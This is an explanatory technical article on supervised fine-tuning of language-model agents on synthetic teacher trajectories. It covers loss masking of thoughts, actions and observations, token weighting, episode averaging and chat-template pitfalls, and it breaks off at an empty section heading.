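# Training language-model agents on synthetic trajectories: likelihood over thoughts and actions

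## Language-model agents and the trajectories they are trained on

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a text editor or a web search. At each step, the model writes some text, and the surrounding software runs any command the text contains and adds the result to the model's input. Agents repair software, search the web for evidence and build spreadsheets. Developers train many of them by imitation. They record a strong model, the teacher, working on thousands of tasks, then train another model, the student, to write what the teacher wrote. The recorded trajectories are called synthetic because no person wrote them.

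### Tokens, probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. MiniMax-M2, which the Chinese company MiniMax describes in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), has a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens. Given the text so far, called the context, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats.

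Training runs the same calculation over a text that already exists. At each position, the training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that comes next and computes the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program adds up the losses over the text and adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total. Because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, lowering the total loss is the same as raising the probability of the whole text, which is why statisticians call the method maximum likelihood.

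Pretraining applies this loss to a large general corpus, which for MiniMax-M2 was 29.2 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same loss to a much smaller set of examples that the developers want the model to imitate. For an agent, those examples are records of agents carrying out tasks.

### A run in three turns

Suppose the task is to fix the function `mean` in `stats.py`. The function crashes on an empty list and should return 0 instead. A short successful run might look like this.

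| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crash comes from `mean`. I should read the code first. | `cat stats.py` | `def mean(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)` |
| 2 | An empty list has length 0, so this divides by zero. I will return 0 in that case. | Replace the return statement with `return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0` | `stats.py updated` |
| 3 | That should fix it. I will run the tests to make sure nothing else broke. | `pytest` | `5 passed` |

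A thought is reasoning that the model writes before it acts. An action is text that takes effect outside the model, here a command or an edit. An observation is what the environment (here, the computer that runs the commands) returns. A turn consists of one thought, one action and one observation, and a trajectory consists of the task followed by all its turns. The thoughts and actions together are called the agent tokens because the model writes them. When the model writes a thought or action, its context includes everything earlier in the trajectory.

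During SFT the student receives the finished record, without running anything, and a loss for each token that it found improbable. If it gives the final `0` of the edit in turn 2 a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is 1.39, and an update that raises the probability to 0.5 halves the loss. Real trajectories are much longer than three turns. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) excluded every coding trajectory above 32,768 tokens, then drew a random sample for training. The sampled runs averaged 41 steps and about 27,000 tokens.

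### From a prompting format to training data

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the three-part turn as a way of prompting. An ordinary agent picks from a set *A* of actions that its environment accepts. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. In this notation, a thought is an action drawn from *L*. It has no effect on the environment and returns no observation; it only lengthens the context from which the model chooses its next action.

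The prompts contained one to six worked examples, and the model, Google's PaLM-540B, was not fine-tuned. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games and the best prompt without thoughts solved 45%. The gap was far smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, with scores of 27.4% for ReAct and 25.7% without thoughts.

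In an early training experiment in the same paper, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in a correct answer. With prompting alone, ReAct had been the worst of four methods at these sizes, because the models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After fine-tuning, it was the best, and the 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with ReAct outperformed the 62-billion-parameter model with any of the four prompting methods. The training target was the full trajectory, including observations, so the models also learned to generate the text returned by Wikipedia.

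Two papers of October 2023 turned this side experiment into a method. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned smaller models on 500 successful trajectories from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which had answered HotpotQA questions with a Google search tool. Fine-tuning raised the score of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, from 14.8 to 26.2, and that of GPT-3.5 from 31.4 to 39.2. GPT-3.5 also took 2.7 seconds per question instead of 9.0, because its prompt no longer included worked examples. When the search tool returned nothing half of the time, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 lost fewer points than the prompted version, falling from 39.2 to 33.6 rather than from 31.4 to 20.8. With only 100 or 200 trajectories, however, the Llama models did not even learn the format.

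Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, widened the range of tasks to six, including shopping on a website, querying a database and operating a Linux system. Each run received a reward between 0 and 1, and they kept only runs with the full reward, except on one very hard web task, where they accepted two thirds. This left 1,866 trajectories from 35,341 instructions. They found that training on agent data alone led to worse performance on unfamiliar tasks than training on a mixture, and settled on one part agent data to four parts ordinary conversation.

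### The usual pipeline in 2026

In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) summarize the pattern that grew out of this work as "a strong teacher acts, the student imitates". Since 2023, the main change has been in the setup around the teacher. The teacher now acts in an executable environment, typically a sealed container where it can run commands, and an automatic checker selects the runs used to train the student. Generating many attempts and keeping those that pass a check is called rejection sampling. For *Marathoner* (2026), the teacher Kimi K3 worked through 53,000 tasks in three agent programs, which yielded 40,820 successful trajectories for a 9-billion-parameter student. In *Fisher-R1* (2026), a smaller study of agents that test statistical hypotheses, 3,851 of 4,611 teacher runs passed a check that the trace was well formed and the verdict correct.

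The MiniMax-M2 report describes such checkers in unusual detail. For software repair, MiniMax starts from code changes that the owners of public GitHub projects have accepted, and an agent builds a container for each. A bug fix succeeds if it passes two groups of tests, one that failed before the repair and one that already passed. In the `stats.py` example, a test with an empty list would belong to the first group and the remaining tests to the second. MiniMax accepts a task only if the original human fix passes both groups.

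Building an application from scratch comes with no such tests, so there a second agent does the checking. It starts the application, clicks through its functions in a browser and judges its appearance; an application that does not start is out at once. In web research a run counts only if its answer rests on evidence that the agent actually retrieved, which guards against answers recited from memory. For office, finance and research tasks MiniMax also rotates among several strong teachers and varies the software around them, so that the student does not come to depend on one layout of tools. In application building, the teacher works under long expert instructions, parts of which MiniMax deletes before training. The student thus learns to follow advice that it never sees. After several rounds of cleaning, the surviving trajectories serve for SFT, and the result is the starting point for reinforcement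 learning. (In its account of that later stage, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* uses "action" for everything the model writes in one step, thought and tool call together.)

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a report on web-research agents from the company MiroMind, describes four training stages: mid-training on single steps such as planning or summarising, SFT on whole expert trajectories, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse runs, and reinforcement learning. MiroMind found that raw trajectories were noisy even when strong models had written them. They contained repeated passages, tool calls with wrong names or unreadable arguments, calls to nonexistent tools, and cases where the agent gave up after an error instead of retrying. MiroMind uses a set of rules to remove these before SFT. The rules listed in the report cover form and conduct, and none tests the final answer. Mid-training,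 by contrast, takes its reasoning and summarising steps only from successful runs and uses a language model as a judge to screen the planning steps. In preference optimisation, the preferred run in each pair must have the right answer.

### How much a success filter is worth

Zeng and colleagues tested filtering directly by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Filtering raised the overall score from 1.34 to 1.96 on the six kinds of task the model was trained on, and from 0.47 to 0.65 on unfamiliar kinds.

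Li and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on some successful trajectories made a model worse. They started from 258,134 coding trajectories by one teacher, of which 155,144 had passed their tests, and ranked the passing ones by a score computed from the event log. A trajectory scores well if its search narrows, its actions match the thoughts before them, and it changes approach after an error. They then fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter model on 1,024 trajectories from different parts of the ranking and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The model solved 24.4% of the issues before fine-tuning, 27.6% after training on the best-ranked trajectories, 24.8% after training on random ones, and 21.8% after training on the worst-ranked. When they dropped the match between thought and action from the ranking, training on the selected trajectories gave only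 23.0%. Li and colleagues trained each condition once, and the 2.8-point gap between best-ranked and random trajectories amounts to 14 issues, so the order of the results is more reliable than the size of the differences.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) makes a similar comparison for agents whose task is to train other models. Selecting trajectories by outcome alone gave an overall score of 26.13, and selecting by conduct alone gave 30.66, although the outcome filter improved results in slightly more of the twelve settings than the conduct filter did.

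*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and finds no benefit from verification. The teacher makes a change to a codebase, writes a description of it, and then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. The check is the share of the original lines that it recovers. With up to 7,400 trajectories, students did equally well whether the check was strict, loose or absent. The paper suggests that even an incorrect run demonstrates useful skills, such as turning an intention into an edit. This result may conflict less with AgentTuning's than it appears to, because a patch that differs from the reference can still be competent, whereas GPT-4's failures in 2023 included runs that got stuck in loops or broke the required format.

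Filtering can also remove useful examples of diagnosis and repair, because these occur in runs that go wrong. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, warns of this risk when only successful runs are kept. Some developers therefore loosen the filter. *VeriGraph* (2026) retains a small fraction of runs with mistakes that the teacher later repaired, and *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) instructs the model that reviews trajectories that final success or failure does not by itself determine a run's training value.

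### Why imitate at all

This kind of learning has an older name in robotics, behaviour cloning. The learner acquires a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, through supervised training to predict what a demonstrator did. Mangannavar and colleagues trace it to Dean Pomerleau's 1991 work. For a language-model agent, the situation is the context, and the agent learns to predict the teacher's next stretch of text.

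Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator, because the model attempts tasks itself, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more probable. In MiroThinker's version, each attempt earns credit for how far its reward exceeds the average of a group of attempts at the same task. If every attempt in the group fails in the same way, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) calls this a cold-start problem, since a model unfamiliar with the tool protocol rarely produces even a valid sequence of actions. A modest amount of imitation can overcome it, as in *TRACE* (2026), which uses 1,200 filtered teacher trajectories to teach the model the answer format and the pattern of tool use before reinforcement learning begins.

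The other reason to use imitation is cost. Reinforcement learning requires live environments throughout training and is sensitive to its settings, while imitation needs the environment only once, when the teacher runs. Shen and colleagues estimate that their SFT recipe is 26 times cheaper than a reinforcement-learning system of equal performance. However, imitation limits the student to roughly the teacher's level. Their best student solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 24.4% before training, but its teacher solved 60.8% under the same context limit. Students matched their teacher when Shen and colleagues specialised them to a single codebase, and they expect that where no stronger teacher exists, further progress may have to come from reinforcement learning. Training therefore commonly starts with imitation and continues with reinforcement learning.

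### What the student should copy

Developers who agree on all of this still differ over which parts of a trajectory the student should learn to write. The 2022 recipe of Yao and colleagues, applied to the `stats.py` run, would train the student to write everything in the table, including tool output such as `5 passed`. Zeng and colleagues compute the loss only on what the model wrote. *ActICL* (2026) does the same, training each student on its own filtered runs and using tool outputs only as context. MiroThinker's SFT also covers thoughts and actions. Mangannavar and colleagues train an agent that chooses among 21 repair programs. They compute the loss on one token per decision, the name of the chosen program, and include no reasoning.

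In the example, the tests ran against the edited file, so they would have passed even if the thought in turn 2 had given a wrong reason for the edit, or none. Passing the tests is evidence that the actions as a whole worked, but it is little evidence that the thoughts between them are sound, and in many trajectories those thoughts make up a large part of the text. The checker therefore does not settle which parts of the record the student should learn to reproduce.

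## The likelihood of a trajectory and the choice of which tokens count

Maximum likelihood partly determines what the student should copy. It excludes text returned by tools from the policy's training and gives every thought and action token the same weight. Any other weighting, such as favouring actions over thoughts or short episodes over long ones, is the developer's choice. Developers make some of these choices by accident, in the software that converts a conversation into tokens.

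### Factoring a trajectory

Let $x$ be the task, and let $z_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ be the thought, action and observation of turn $t$. The context at the start of that turn is $c_t = (x, z_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$. As *AgentGym* (2024) sets out for ReAct-style agents, the model first samples a thought given the context, then an action given the context and that thought. The environment then returns an observation. By the chain rule of probability, a trajectory of $T$ turns has the probability

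$$P_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(z_t \mid c_t)\; \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t, z_t)\; P_E(o_t \mid x, a_{1:t}, o_{1:t-1}).$$

The factor $P_E$ describes the environment. In the `stats.py` run, it includes the probability that `pytest` prints `5 passed`, given the files as the earlier actions left them. Thoughts do not appear in it, because the environment receives only actions. The weights $\theta$ do not appear in it either, and this matters once the product becomes a sum of logarithms:

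$$\log P_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid c_t) + \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t, z_t)\big] + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_E(o_t \mid x, a_{1:t}, o_{1:t-1}).$$

Training changes only $\theta$, so the second sum is constant and its gradient is zero. The weights that maximise the first sum therefore also maximise the total, and training does not require knowing $P_E$. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes the same product for multi-turn agents and puts no loss on observations. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) uses the same property to compare two agents, because the environment terms cancel in the ratio of their likelihoods when both act in the same environment.

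The student also assigns probabilities to observation tokens, since a language model predicts every token in its input. These probabilities are the student's own predictions of the environment and are distinct from $P_E$. The running agent never uses them, because the software supplies the real output. Training with a loss on observation tokens teaches the student to predict the environment as well as to act. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) adds such a loss with an adjustable weight.

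Averaged over the teacher's trajectories, the remaining loss has a simple interpretation. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026) notes that it equals, up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher to the student,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{teach}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\text{teach}}}\big[\log p_{\text{teach}}(\tau) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The loss is large wherever the teacher does something to which the student assigns low probability, so training pushes the student to cover everything the teacher does. Good behaviour that the teacher never showed does not reduce the loss. The constant measures the teacher's variability. A teacher can word the same thought in many ways, so even a perfect imitator would have a substantial loss on the thoughts.

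### A weight for every token

A thought or an action is a string of tokens, so each policy factor is itself a product of token probabilities. Number all the tokens of a trajectory $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and give each a weight $w_i$. Most of the losses in use are then versions of one formula:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i}.$$

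Agent training usually sets $w_i = 1$ for thoughts and actions and $w_i = 0$ for the task, the system prompt and the observations. If thoughts also get a weight of 0, the objective measures the probability of the teacher's actions given the teacher's thoughts, not the likelihood of the trajectory.

A token with zero weight in the loss is still visible to the model. *TriPhysBench* (2026) separates the loss mask, which selects the tokens to predict, from the attention mask, which determines what the model can read. In the `stats.py` run, the student learns which edit to write after reading the source code of `mean`, but does not learn to write that source code. Observations therefore still influence the update, though *ACC* (2026) points out that they do so only through the later agent tokens that depend on them.

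Token weights need care at the edges of a turn. The model's output at each position predicts the next token, so the weights must shift by one position; *OpenTinker* (2026) attaches them to the target tokens for this reason. Without the shift, training would skip the first token of every thought and include the first token of every observation. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) trains on tags and brackets at the same weight as the text around them. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) includes the markers that end the reasoning and the turn among the action tokens, so the student also learns when to stop.

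The following invented turn shows how much the weights matter. Losses are in nats, the unit that results from natural logarithms.

| Part of the turn | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | 60 | 0.8 | 48 |
| Action | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Observation | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |

The mean loss for the same model and text depends on which tokens count. It is 350/270 = 1.30 over all 270 tokens, and observations account for 86% of it. It is 50/70 = 0.71 over the 70 agent tokens, and the thought accounts for 96% of that. It is 0.20 over the action alone.

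Most developers watch the second figure during training, but it contains almost no information about the action. A 5% drop in the loss on the thought would lower the average even if the loss on the action doubled.

The imbalance can be smaller in real data. Sandha and colleagues built a set of coding examples in which 83% of the tokens were context, 11% were thoughts in the turns selected for training, and fewer than 6% were actions. A standard loss on agent tokens would have put about two thirds of its weight on the thoughts. The median action was 79 tokens long.

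### Short and long episodes

A training step covers a batch of trajectories, and there are several ways to average over them. Suppose a batch contains a short episode with 3 turns and 210 agent tokens, and a long one with 30 turns and 6,000 agent tokens.

| Method of averaging | Weight of the short episode | Weight of the long episode | Weight of a token in the short episode relative to one in the long |
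|---|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens | 3% | 97% | 1 |
| Within each turn, then over turns | 9% | 91% | 2.9 |
| Within each trajectory, then over trajectories | 50% | 50% | 29 |

The log-likelihood of a dataset is a sum over its tokens, so strict maximum likelihood corresponds to the first row. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* uses this sum, even though demonstrations with more trained tokens then contribute more. However, benchmarks count solved tasks, so a developer may not want one long episode to outweigh dozens of short ones. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* divides by the number of trained tokens so that long trajectories full of tool calls do not dominate.

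*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, describes using both methods in sequence. With a single stage of SFT, the model became markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. NVIDIA then used two stages, the first with the average over all tokens, to build strong reasoning, and the second with the average per conversation. This restored performance on the affected tasks and kept the reasoning. The second stage also used longer inputs and a smaller batch, so the change of average may not explain all of the improvement.

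The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same effect in a model that reads documents. General text recognition made up 22.8% of the training examples but only 5.2% of the trained tokens, because its answers are short. Averaging per example gave better results than averaging over tokens on this and other short-answer tasks. Agents have a similar problem within a single trajectory, where a tool call of a few words follows a long thought. Averaging per trajectory does not help there, because it changes the balance between trajectories but not the balance between thought and action within each one.

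*LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) describes a compromise, used to train a model of text and images on examples that vary in length by up to a factor of a hundred. Its developers found that averaging over tokens lets long examples dominate, while averaging per example encourages brevity, so they scale the loss by the inverse square root of the number of tokens to predict. Applied to the summed losses of the two invented episodes, this scaling would give the short one 16% of the weight.

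Without such a correction, a small part of the data can dominate training. Sandha and colleagues trained on 1,590 trajectories from four sources and averaged the loss over all action tokens in a step. One source, synthetic software-engineering tasks, supplied only 188 trajectories (12%) but 51% of the action tokens. Another supplied 969 trajectories but only 27% of the action tokens, so trajectory counts give a poor idea of what the model learned from.

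Batching also distorts how much each token counts. Training programs often divide a batch's total loss by its number of trained tokens, which varies between batches. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), on speech models, shows that a token then counts for more in a batch with few trained tokens. Dividing every batch's loss by the same constant removes the difference.

### Weights other than 0 and 1

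Token weights can also vary within the agent's own text. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*. They separated reasoning tokens, which are specific to a task, from boilerplate tokens, such as field names and stock phrases like "I should call", which recur across tasks. They were concerned that a model trained on both equally would overfit the boilerplate and learn too little of the rest.

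To tell boilerplate tokens from reasoning tokens, they took 1% of the training data and shuffled the outputs, so that each task was followed by the answer to another. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on these mismatched pairs, from which it could learn only what does not depend on the task. They then computed the loss of every token in the real data under both the copy and the original model. They labelled a token boilerplate if its loss was no higher under the copy than under the original, and reasoning if it was higher. On format tokens, where the correct label is known, the error rate was 0.8% on one dataset and 2.6% on the other.

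Their training loss weights the two groups according to how much loss each still has. With $\mathcal{L}_r$ for the reasoning tokens and $\mathcal{L}_b$ for the boilerplate,

$$\mathcal{L} = \omega_r \mathcal{L}_r + \omega_b \mathcal{L}_b, \qquad \omega_r = \frac{e^{\mathcal{L}_r/\kappa}}{e^{\mathcal{L}_r/\kappa} + e^{\mathcal{L}_b/\kappa}}, \qquad \omega_b = 1 - \omega_r.$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the weights respond to the difference between $\mathcal{L}_r$ and $\mathcal{L}_b$. When $\mathcal{L}_r$ exceeds $\mathcal{L}_b$ by $\kappa$, the reasoning tokens receive 73% of the weight, and as the gap closes, both weights approach 50%.

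On four tool-use benchmarks, the method raised the average score of Llama-3-8B from 52.5 with ordinary SFT to 59.3, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.4 to 60.0. Scores rose most on Nexus, a benchmark of nested tool calls unlike the training tasks, from 14.0 to 27.8 and from 19.5 to 32.0 respectively. Fixed weights on the same two groups gave averages of 57.9 and 57.5. When Ye and colleagues instead reweighted format tokens that they identified with hand-written patterns, the averages fell below those of ordinary SFT, to 44.5 and 49.3.

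The method's division of tokens into reasoning and boilerplate does not match the division into thoughts and actions. In one example, a thought named the function `smart_phones_for_amazon_api_v2` and the action then repeated the name. In the thought, the method labelled only the `smart_phones` part as reasoning, perhaps because many function names share the rest. In the action, it labelled the name as boilerplate. This is because the shuffling moves whole outputs, so each action still follows its own thought and remains easy to predict. The method therefore lowers the weight of many action tokens. The experiments date from 2024 and used 8-billion-parameter models and texts of at most 3,072 tokens. The method also assumes that boilerplate is uniform across examples, which may not be true of long thoughts by current reasoning models.

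*Agentic Graph Token Reasoning* (Peng, 2026) instead gives more weight to the final answer. The agent classifies items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, by choosing which part of the network to inspect and then answering. Its trajectories contain no written thoughts. Each token of the final answer has a weight of 20 and every other agent token a weight of 1, so that the surface format does not outweigh the decision. Peng reports no run with a different weight and uses the same weight for the baselines that also read encoded network data, so the results do not show how much the weighting contributes.

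A weight of 20 on the ten action tokens of the invented turn would raise the action's share of the agent loss from 4% to 45%. It would also make the loss larger, because Peng divides by the number of tokens rather than by the sum of the weights. For the invented turn, this gives 88/70 = 1.26 instead of 88/260 = 0.34, and gradients 3.7 times as large. Common optimisers largely cancel a constant factor, but this factor grows with the answer's share of the trajectory, so trajectories with relatively long answers gain extra influence.

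### Token boundaries and re-tokenisation

To use the formula, the developer must know who wrote each token, but agent software usually stores an episode as a list of text messages. A chat template, a small program that comes with the model, joins the messages into one string and adds markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. A tokenizer then splits the string into tokens.

Converting the whole list of messages into tokens after the episode ends causes problems that Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains. The result is a single sequence with no record of which tokens the model wrote, so the developer has to find them by searching for markers, which differ from one model family to the next. The tokens can also differ from the ones the model originally produced, because several token sequences can spell the same text. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues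 (2026) describe a model that wrote "having" as `h` and `aving`, which the tokenizer later split into `hav` and `ing`. They also found that the text itself can change, because some templates add or drop text as a conversation grows and some tool software repairs malformed calls before storing them.

Both sources discuss reinforcement learning, which depends on the exact tokens that the model sampled. Imitating another model depends less on the exact tokens, since the teacher often uses a different tokenizer and the text has to be tokenized again for the student anyway. In both cases, a misplaced boundary between an action and a tool's output is harmful because it either trains the student to write the beginning of the output or leaves the end of the action out of training.

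Hugging Face recommends never converting the model's tokens to text and back. The program appends each token to a running list as it arrives and records its loss weight. For a tool result, the program applies the template to a dummy conversation with and without the result and appends the difference. This works only if adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and all but Qwen3 met this condition. Qwen3's template inserts an empty thought before a tool call only while that call is the last message, so adding a result removes that thought. Changing one line of the template fixed the problem.

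Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a failure that is harder to notice. A widely used training library uses special markers in the chat template to find the model's text, but Qwen3.5's template lacks them. When set to train only on the model's text, some versions of the library stop with an error, while others set every token's weight in the loss to zero. In the second case the run continues and its loss curve can look plausible, but the model learns nothing. Verma adds the markers to the template and a check before training that the weights do not sum to zero.

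### Templates that delete earlier thoughts

Thoughts take up much of the context, and many chat templates remove those of earlier turns before the model writes the next one. If the training text keeps them, the student learns from contexts that differ from the ones it sees in use. In the `stats.py` example, the student would learn to write the third thought after reading the second, which explains why an empty list causes the crash. In use, it would see only the earlier commands and their output. In the notation above, training fits $\pi_\theta(z_t \mid c_t)$, while the running agent samples from $\pi_\theta(z_t \mid \tilde c_t)$, where $\tilde c_t$ is the context without its thoughts.

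Applying the same template to the finished training text causes a different problem. The template deletes every thought except the last, so the deleted thoughts can't count toward the loss. If the earlier actions still count, the student learns to act without thinking first in those turns, and the developer has unintentionally done thought-free training.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) shows how strongly a model's behaviour can depend on whether the history includes its earlier thoughts. In a plain-text format, a base model wrote almost no reasoning (fewer than 20 characters) in 82% of turns when the history contained only commands, compared with 16% when its earlier thoughts remained. For a post-trained model, the figures were 87% and 13%. In the chat format, every turn included reasoning with either kind of history, but Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters per turn without its earlier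 thoughts and about 3,600 with them, which suggests that it was redoing reasoning it could no longer read.

Keeping earlier thoughts in the context usually improves results, though not always. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found gains of about 2–5% for reasoning models on a benchmark of multi-turn tool calls. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that M2 did consistently better when earlier thoughts were kept than when they were removed before each call, above all in web research and software engineering. MiniMax designed M2 to carry its thoughts forward, so removing them may have hurt partly because the resulting context was unfamiliar. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found no benefit in simulated social conversations, where the goal score was 8.01 with earlier reasoning and 8.19 without it.

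The setting can also distort comparisons between models. Sandha and colleagues fine-tuned a Nemotron model whose template deletes past reasoning by default. They kept that reasoning, both in the training data and in their tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In their tests, the model scored 63.3 before fine-tuning, while NVIDIA had reported 60.7. Their fine-tuned model scored 69.1, a gain of 8.4 points over NVIDIA's figure but only 5.8 over their own measurement.

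Verma's rule is to use the same template for training and inference. When the template deletes thoughts, following the rule requires a separate training example for each turn, containing exactly the context the agent would have at that point.

### Cutting long trajectories into rows

Training on each turn as a separate example, with its full history, takes more compute because the earlier turns are repeated. For a run of 40 equally long turns, these examples contain about 20 times as many tokens as the run itself. A language model can instead compute the loss on every turn in a single pass, provided that each turn's context is the beginning of the same text. *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) trains on complete trajectories for this reason. It rejects a short history window, which takes less compute, because it can cut off information that later turns need.

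Some trajectories are too long for a single pass. Li and colleagues left them out, but this removes the longest tasks. Sandha and colleagues divided them into rows, the units that a training program processes, of at most 64,000 tokens. Each row ends at one of the agent's turns, and if the row is too long, its earliest turns are dropped. Only some of the turns in a row carry loss, and the others serve as context. This produced 3,767 overlapping rows from 1,590 trajectories. A turn that carries loss in two rows counts twice, so if all turns are to count equally, the mask must ensure that each carries loss in only one row.

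Tokens need a similar division when software summarises its own history because the context is full. The model then reads the summary instead of the text it replaced. For reinforcement learning, Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last such change as context and computing the loss only on what follows. In an episode with many summaries, this can leave only a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

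A program that averages per row gives more weight to trajectories that are split into more rows. He and colleagues give an example with three episodes: one has rows of 50 and 100 tokens, one has three rows of 30, and one has a single row of 40. Averaging per row gives the second episode half of the total weight, although it contains only about a third of the tokens. Averaging per episode gives each episode a third of the weight. In their reinforcement-learning runs with a coding agent, an episode produced 2.4 rows on average, often only because re-tokenisation had broken the sequence.

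They reject averaging per row on principle and tested the other two methods. In two runs that computed credit for success per episode, the best validation score was 33.1% when averaging over all tokens and 38.2% when averaging per episode. A baseline that also averaged over all tokens, but computed credit per row, reached 35.0%. They attribute the weaker result to instability when a batch contains many long failed attempts. SFT on successful runs doesn't train against failed attempts, so the advantage of averaging per episode may not carry over. Trajectories with many rows still get unequal weight in SFT, for the same reason.

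## Three objectives that differ in how they treat the thought

A loss mask also determines which probability the training raises. Take a single turn, with $h$ for the history (everything in the context when the turn begins), $z$ for the thought and $a$ for the action. The full loss maximises the joint log-probability of the teacher's thought and action:

$$\log p(z, a \mid h) = \log p(z \mid h) + \log p(a \mid h, z).$$

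The masked-thought loss drops the first term and maximises the conditional log-probability $\log p(a \mid h, z)$. The student receives the teacher's thought as context and learns only to predict the action that follows it.

The third quantity is the marginal log-probability of the action,

$$\log p(a \mid h) = \log \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, z'),$$

where the sum runs over every thought $z'$ that the student might write. It measures how likely the student is to take the teacher's action after writing a thought of its own, as it must in use. No loss mask can produce this objective, because it depends on thoughts that are not in the data.

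Thought-free training, a fourth case, deletes the thoughts from the data, so the student learns to act without thinking first. It learns $p(a \mid h, \varnothing)$, the probability of the action after an empty thought. Papers often write this as $p(a \mid h)$ too, but the marginal $p(a \mid h)$ describes an agent that thinks and then acts. One network can assign very different values to these two probabilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, measure the thought-free probability in models trained to think by starting the response with the marker that opens an action.

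### One turn with two possible thoughts

Suppose the student has just read the code of `mean` in `stats.py` and can write only two thoughts. The first, $z_1$, is that callers should not pass an empty list, so the function should raise an error. The second, $z_2$, is that the function should return 0 for an empty list, as the task requires. The student writes $z_1$ with probability 0.9 and $z_2$ with probability 0.1. It makes the right edit with probability 0.2 after $z_1$ and 0.9 after $z_2$. The teacher wrote $z_2$ and made the right edit.

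| Objective | Probability of the teacher's data | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint (full loss) | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 2.41 |
| Conditional (masked-thought loss) | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Marginal | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 1.31 |

The student makes the right edit 27% of the time, even though its conditional loss is close to zero. That loss scores only the action that follows $z_2$, a thought the student writes in one of ten attempts. If training made the right edit certain after $z_2$ and changed nothing else, the conditional loss would fall to zero, but the success rate would rise only to 28%. Raising the probability of $z_2$ to 0.5 instead would lift the success rate to 55% and lower the joint loss from 2.41 to 0.80, without changing the conditional loss.

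The joint loss can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose $z_1$ were only a rewording of $z_2$, and the right edit followed either one 90% of the time. The student would then succeed 90% of the time, but its joint loss would still be 2.41 because it would write the teacher's exact words only one time in ten.

If the thought does not affect the action, the conditional and marginal losses are equal. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes close to this case. It fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-235B on outputs in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before answering arithmetic problems. Some runs computed the loss on the whole output and others only on the tokens after `Answer:`. Accuracy rose in both cases, but the student did not improve further by writing the filler.

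### How the conditional loss can still change the thoughts

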